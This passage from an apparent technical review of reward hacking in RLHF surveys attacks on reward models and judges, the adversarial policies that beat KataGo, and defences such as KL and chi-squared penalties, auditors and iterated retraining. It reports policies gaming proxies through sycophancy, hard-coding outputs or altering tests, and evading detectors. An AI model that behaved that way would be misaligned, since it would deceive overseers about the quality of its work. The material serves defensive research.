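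Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total computing time from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. A method that needs less computation, adding randomly chosen responses to other prompts as bad examples, also did fairly well, though training was less stable. All these comparisons of trained policies used other models as judges. Adv-RM has since become a baseline for newer defences, including the one in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026).

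### Attacks of other kinds

Adv-RM tests a reward model only against the responses its own attacker learns to write. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several attacks and defences across reward models, retrievers and rerankers. Retrievers and rerankers are search models that score how relevant a text is to a query. For reward models, most attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one. The edits can be misspellings and shuffled words, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or plausible word substitutions that another language model proposes. Another attack inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises.

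They then trained reward models against individual attacks and against a combination of them. The combined training also slightly perturbed the network's internal representation of each token. The table gives attack success rates for a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

| Attack | No hardening | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Trained on inserted sentences | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
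| Misspellings and shuffled words | 93.3% | 73.7% | 85.0% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 64.7% |
| Plausible substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 2.04% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack gave uneven protection against the others. Training against a combination of attacks worked best overall, but plausible substitutions still succeeded almost every time, though the average number of editing steps rose from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps and found that lower limits make a model look more robust than it is.

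The hardened reward models also trained somewhat better policies. The 8-billion-parameter policies trained on them won about 46% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. They also stayed closer to the starting policy. Accuracy on standard preference tests hardly changed, at 62.9% against 63.3%, so this hardening avoided the large loss of accuracy that had worried robustness researchers in image classification.

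Attacks can also use text that isn't natural language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker whose output passes through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary before the reward model scores it. The scrambling turns the attacker's tokens into meaningless fragments, and training favors the fragments that score well. The method needs only the scores, not a second model or access to the reward model's internals.

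The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Two versions of the attack produced gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts 97.6% and 100% of the time. The rates against a second reward model were 97.9% and 92.9%. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, so optimization was needed to find the particular gibberish that the reward models overrate.

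People would reject these gibberish responses at a glance. Zhang and colleagues produced them by scrambling the vocabulary and removing the KL penalty, so a normal policy would be very unlikely to write them. The experiment shows that severe errors exist and that scores alone are enough to find them, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would reach them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether training on such gibberish would fix the problem.

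### Repairing a rubric before training

When the proxy is an LLM judge with a rubric, a developer can rewrite the criteria instead of retraining a network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rubric Armor* with a loop of attack and repair. One model writes a seriously flawed response meant to satisfy every criterion. The judge checks that it earns full marks, and another model confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

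In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name of the capital, and the repaired rubric also catches the location error.

Yang and colleagues measured how often each rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score. The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% over nine test sets, against 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Much of the gain depended on the attacker writing responses with deliberate defects. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate ones. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style.

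These results are stronger evidence that the rubrics improved than that they resist gaming, because Yang and colleagues did not track true quality as optimization increased. The repair also relies on a model to recognize defects, so any flaw the model misses stays in the rubric. Accuracy levelled off after several rounds as fewer attacks succeeded, which Yang and colleagues interpret as convergence.

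### Does a failed attack mean a robust proxy?

Both Adv-RM and Rubric Armor stop when their own attack stops producing improvements. An attack can fail because the target has no exploitable errors left, or because the attacker is too weak or searches in the wrong place. Bukharin and colleagues train a new attacker in each round, which is a better test than replaying old attacks. But they use the same method every round and, as Tamber and colleagues note, did not try standard attacks on the hardened models.

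The best evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Amateurs could beat the attacker. It won against KataGo because it got KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured.

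*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit FAR.AI, uses this result in a broader argument. Many alignment plans rely on helper models to train or check the main AI system. FAR.AI expects these helpers to be exploitable by default, because every serious machine-learning system targeted by a well-resourced attacker has proved vulnerable. A reward model is especially exposed, since training rewards the main system for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Go should have favored defenders, because the programs far exceed human ability, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training consists of playing against an opponent.

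FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would afterward, and 35% that they never would. It used "solved" to mean only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI therefore preferred alignment methods that tolerate faulty helper models over a plan that depends on making those models robust.

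KataGo's developer responded to the attack by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the original attacker never won against the retrained program. But after further training against this version, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick.

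Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the program's compute, beat it 81% of the time at a moderate level of search. In three earlier rounds the attacker had done relatively poorly, which might have suggested that the defence was working. But the final attacker also beat the programs from those rounds, even when they searched deeply. The researchers conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck and the programs had not become more robust.

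Defence did make attacks harder. When the final program searched eight times as many positions per move, the new attacker won only 4% of games, although the attacker from the last training round still won 42% even when the program searched far deeper. Training against any fixed attack also took little compute. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so faster ways to generate varied attacks might help the defender.

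### Do reward models need this kind of robustness?

A Go program has to withstand any opponent, while a reward model only has to guide one policy for a limited time. Critics of FAR.AI's argument therefore say that standard RLHF already contains enough adversarial training. When the policy starts to exploit an error, the bad responses appear among the samples that people label, and the next reward model learns to reject them. The reward model only has to be accurate on responses like those the current policy produces. On this view, a less robust reward model requires more labels, but the process still works as long as the exploits don't also fool the labelers.

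Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a co-author of both Go studies, accepts much of this and agrees that fresh human feedback makes RLHF fail more gracefully. But if people must correct nearly every exploit separately, Gleave argues, the cost of labeling could grow exponentially, and the developer might as well drop the reward model and train on human judgments directly. Deliberate adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, and Gleave sees no reason why the accidental adversarial training in RLHF should do better. Teaching a policy abilities beyond those in its human examples would also take much more training, so the policy may find exploits faster than people can label them.

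Gleave and the critics also disagree about the harm. The critics expect an exploited reward model to produce a less useful product, which companies have good reason to fix. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behavior even temporarily could strengthen a part of the policy that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide.

Another reply is that the KL penalty may keep a policy from ever reaching the worst errors. Suppose the starting policy would write some kind of gibberish with probability e^−1000. A policy within K nats of it can write that gibberish with probability at most (K + log 2)/1,000, or about 1% when K is 10. The penalty therefore makes the most bizarre attacks less worrying for ordinary training, but it offers little protection against errors on normal-looking text, such as a judge giving credit when only half of a two-part criterion is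 met. Gleave agrees that the penalty helps, but points out that it also holds back a policy that needs to learn something new and preserves the starting model's faults.

Some critics also suggested using DPO to avoid a separate reward model. Gleave guessed that the problem would remain in implicit form, and Rafailov and colleagues later found that it did.

The most hopeful reply is that proxies will become more robust as they become more capable. Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and stronger judges gave far fewer marks to empty openers such as "Solution". FAR.AI accepts that better models are often more robust, and proposes measuring whether robustness improves as fast as capability does. But greater capability doesn't guarantee robustness, since KataGo still had its weakness when it played far better than any human. The reward models in the 2026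 attacks had at most 8 billion parameters, so those results show little about how a frontier model would fare as the judge, and the policy training against it would probably be more capable too.

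## Does limiting, watching or renewing the proxy work instead?

Hardening the proxy still leaves errors that new attacks can exploit, so developers may also need methods that tolerate a faulty proxy. They can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, watch for gaming during training, or keep changing the proxy so that the policy has less time to learn each version's errors.

### The KL penalty as a limit

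RLHF with a KL penalty maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If one response scores three points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 20 when β is 1 and about 400 when β is 0.5. These factors are the same whether or not the response deserves the extra points, so the penalty limits gaming only by limiting all optimization.

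Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, gold reward was the same regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would. It also produced a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why the built-in limit on each update in PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm, seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did.

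The penalty takes little extra compute and can keep a run from going past the point where true quality peaks. But a developer who doesn't know where that point is can't tell which β to choose, just as they can't tell when to stop the run.

### Limits that follow from correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) looked for a limit with a guarantee. They require only that the proxy correlate with true reward over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as the one RLHF starts from. This requirement is much weaker than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a useful proxy had to rank every policy correctly. They define reward hacking as optimizing for the proxy and ending up with a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

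One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. When the automated cars maximize it, they block the on-ramps, so the highway moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation observed in their driving doesn't account for it.

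To see how a guarantee follows, rescale both rewards so that each has mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. If their correlation is ρ, then

proxy = ρ × true reward + √(1 − ρ²) × error

where the error has the same mean and standard deviation and is uncorrelated with true reward. A new policy can raise its average error by visiting the states where the error is large. Let μ(s, a) be how often the new policy reaches state s and takes action a, and μ₀(s, a) the same for the reference policy. The average error can rise by at most √χ², where

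χ² = E[ μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 ]

and E averages over the new policy's visits. Subtracting this worst case from the proxy's gain leaves

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) √χ² ) / ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by two standard deviations. If χ² is 6.25, true reward has risen by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the bound is −1.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximize the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

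This chi-squared penalty is much harsher than KL on behavior that the reference policy almost never shows. An action that has become 1,000 times as frequent counts as about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average. The gibberish in the earlier example, with a starting probability of e^−1000, could appear about 1% of the time within a KL limit of 10 nats, but that 1% would add about e^991 to the chi-squared penalty.

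The penalty also covers the states a policy reaches, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only its choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response but differ for agents that act over many steps.

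The table gives true reward, where higher is better. In the tomato task, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
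| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Any penalty prevented the worst outcomes. The chi-squared penalty helped most in the glucose and tomato tasks, but its advantage in RLHF was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which developers cannot see in practice.

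Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the same definition but train the policy for the worst case directly. They consider every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy, and maximize what the policy would earn under the least favorable one. The solution is

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

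Part of the policy's movement raised the proxy, and this formula no longer counts that part as possible error. In the earlier example with χ² of 6.25, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.63 to 0.70 standard deviations. In experiments on the same five tasks, the new policies did better in the worst case and remained competitive on true reward.

The guarantee holds only if ρ is right, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Both methods also need an extra network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this network too little, so their policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Longer training reduced the problem,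 but in two tasks the network may still have missed rare states. The limit on the learned proxy therefore depends on a second learned model being accurate where it has the least data.

### Watching for gaming

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed anomaly detectors as a second remedy in 2021. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced Polynomaly, a benchmark for such detectors. They found that reward hacking can begin abruptly as agents become more capable, so gradual trends may give developers little warning. In the benchmark, a detector receives one trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable though not optimal. It must then label other policies acceptable or problematic without seeing their true reward. But a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better, so a detector that flags every difference would also flag improvements.

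Beigi, Jin and colleagues use a more specific detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They first train two models, the Auditor and the Hacker, against a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small network that takes as input the reward model's internal representation of a response, just before the final score, and estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker is a language model that is rewarded more for a high score and less when the Auditor's estimate is low.

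The Auditor needs examples of good and bad responses. For the good ones, Beigi and colleagues use responses that people preferred, which they also checked against task-specific measures. For the bad ones, they use Hacker responses that outscore the preferred response for unusual reasons. Inside the reward model, the step from a rejected response to a preferred one has a direction. A Hacker response is suspicious if it scores very highly but lies in a different direction.

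Once the Auditor is trained, it stays fixed and scales down the reward for an ordinary policy:

reward = r(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ

where A is the Auditor's probability and γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one rated at 0.2 keeps 4%. (The formula assumes positive scores, since shrinking a negative score would raise it.) On 500 good responses and 500 exploits with equally high rewards, the Auditor's average ratings were 0.89 and 0.21. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

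The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means hard-coding expected outputs or altering the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
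| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced gaming but also lowered helpfulness by nine points, as one would expect because it limits all optimization. The Auditor lowered helpfulness by almost nothing. In this experiment, it also worked better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's responses, although the model was retrained only once.

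Gaming transferred between domains: training a Hacker only to game code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Protection transferred less evenly. In a test of length bias, an Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 162 achieved by an Auditor trained on length bias. But it reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. Developers can therefore expect only partial protection against types of exploit they have not anticipated.

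### Does the watcher become a second proxy?

Once the Auditor's rating affects the reward, the policy maximizes a new learned score made of two networks. A bad response that both networks misjudge can still get a high reward. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can withstand this because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and an ordinary policy puts less pressure on it. In their runs, true performance kept pace with reward for longer.

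However, the policy still gamed code 18.4% of the time, up from 3.8% before training. Beigi and colleagues also trained the Hacker on the scaled-down reward, which the final policy maximizes. This Hacker drifted toward ordinary good answers, but its yield of verified exploits was still 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the standard Hacker. The Auditor was still learning then, so the finished one might do better. A stricter test, suggested by the Go experiments, would be to train a new attacker against the finished Auditor for a long time. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss exploits that lie in the same internal direction as good responses, or that come from faults in the preference data. It also requires access to the reward model's internals.

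A developer can avoid most of this pressure by keeping the detector out of the reward and using it only to halt a run or call for human review. The policy then gets no reward for evading it. Some pressure returns if the developer restarts training until the detector flags nothing, but choosing among ten runs applies only as much pressure as best-of-n sampling with n = 10.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a detector that could work this way. The detector changes features of a response that should not matter, such as its formatting, and checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the score depends heavily on such features and little on content, the policy is probably gaming the judge. On 1,200 human-labelled language-model outputs, about 74% of the detector's alarms were correct, and it caught about 79% of the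 gaming. Its warnings came before quality declined. Because about one alarm in four was false, the detector is better suited to prompting an inspection than to stopping runs automatically. Akter and colleagues also used it to correct training. This raised the human win rate by 8.3 points, but it exposes the detector to the same pressure as the Auditor.

### Retraining the reward model

In iterated RLHF, a developer trains the policy for a while, collects human comparisons of its latest responses, and trains a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), where β is now the coefficient that measures how fast gains erode. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and adds

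(d/k) ( α − β log(d/k) )

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the k rounds together give

R = d ( α − β log d + β log k )

The gain from renewal is therefore βd log k. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, a single round ends with a gold reward of −1.5 and four rounds end with 5.4. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Renewal does not change the α term, so it does not help with errors such as ordinary noise in the proxy.

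The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also fail when k is large, because the curve is wrong for very short distances.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human labelers and scored responses to 1,000 instructions per round. After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the starting policy fell to negative gold scores. By the fourth round, policies that started afresh each round kept positive scores at such distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank, with most of the improvement coming within three rounds, but some overoptimization remained.

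Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data, which Gao and colleagues had already found to help. But reward models trained on only the newest comparisons, or on a sample of constant size, also did far better than the first model. Fresh comparisons therefore help even when their number does not grow.

The experiment agrees with the prediction that returns diminish. But the formula assumes that the policy continues from where the last round ended, and when Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Resetting the policy to its starting point each round was the most reliable. Their rounds were long enough to pass the peak, whereas the formula shows a benefit for rounds that stop before it. Resetting also discards whatever the policy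 had learned, and every round needs new labels.

### Changing the rubric at every step

A developer who trains with a rubric can vary the proxy without new labels. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to meet the "well-organized" criterion gets no reward for the summary when that criterion is removed.

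Averaged over many steps, dropout still favors the same responses as the full rubric, but it adds noise. The noise is greater when a response's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead by four points, one through a single criterion worth four and the other through four criteria worth one each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1. This may slow the learning of narrow tricks, though Yang, Guo and colleagues treat that as an intuition, not an established cause.

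In one study, GPT-4o-mini judged 8-billion-parameter policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, provided the gold score. Under a fixed medical rubric, the gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked near step 240 and then declined while the training judge's score kept rising. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, a test of scientific questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

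| Test | Criteria removed | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average gap, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

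On ResearchQA, removing half the criteria reduced the decline from 21.5 points to 16.4, so about three quarters of it remained. The advantage over the fixed rubric lasted through two full passes over the training data. Removing 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric was left to define a good answer.

The medical gains are less certain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated one medical setting, with a 4-billion-parameter policy and half the criteria removed. The first run averaged 26.2 and the second 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the fixed rubric. The same variation affects their comparison with a refinement that removes similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a removed criterion cannot keep rewarding the same trick. It scored higher in all six combinations of subject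 and model size, but in the repeated setting it beat only the weaker of the two ordinary runs.

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, so it mainly helps developers who train for too long. On ResearchQA, the policy trained on the fixed rubric peaked at 67.5% near step 200, while both dropout policies had fallen to about 53% by step 600. A developer able to run the stronger judge every 20 steps, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did, would have gained more from keeping the early checkpoint than from using dropout.
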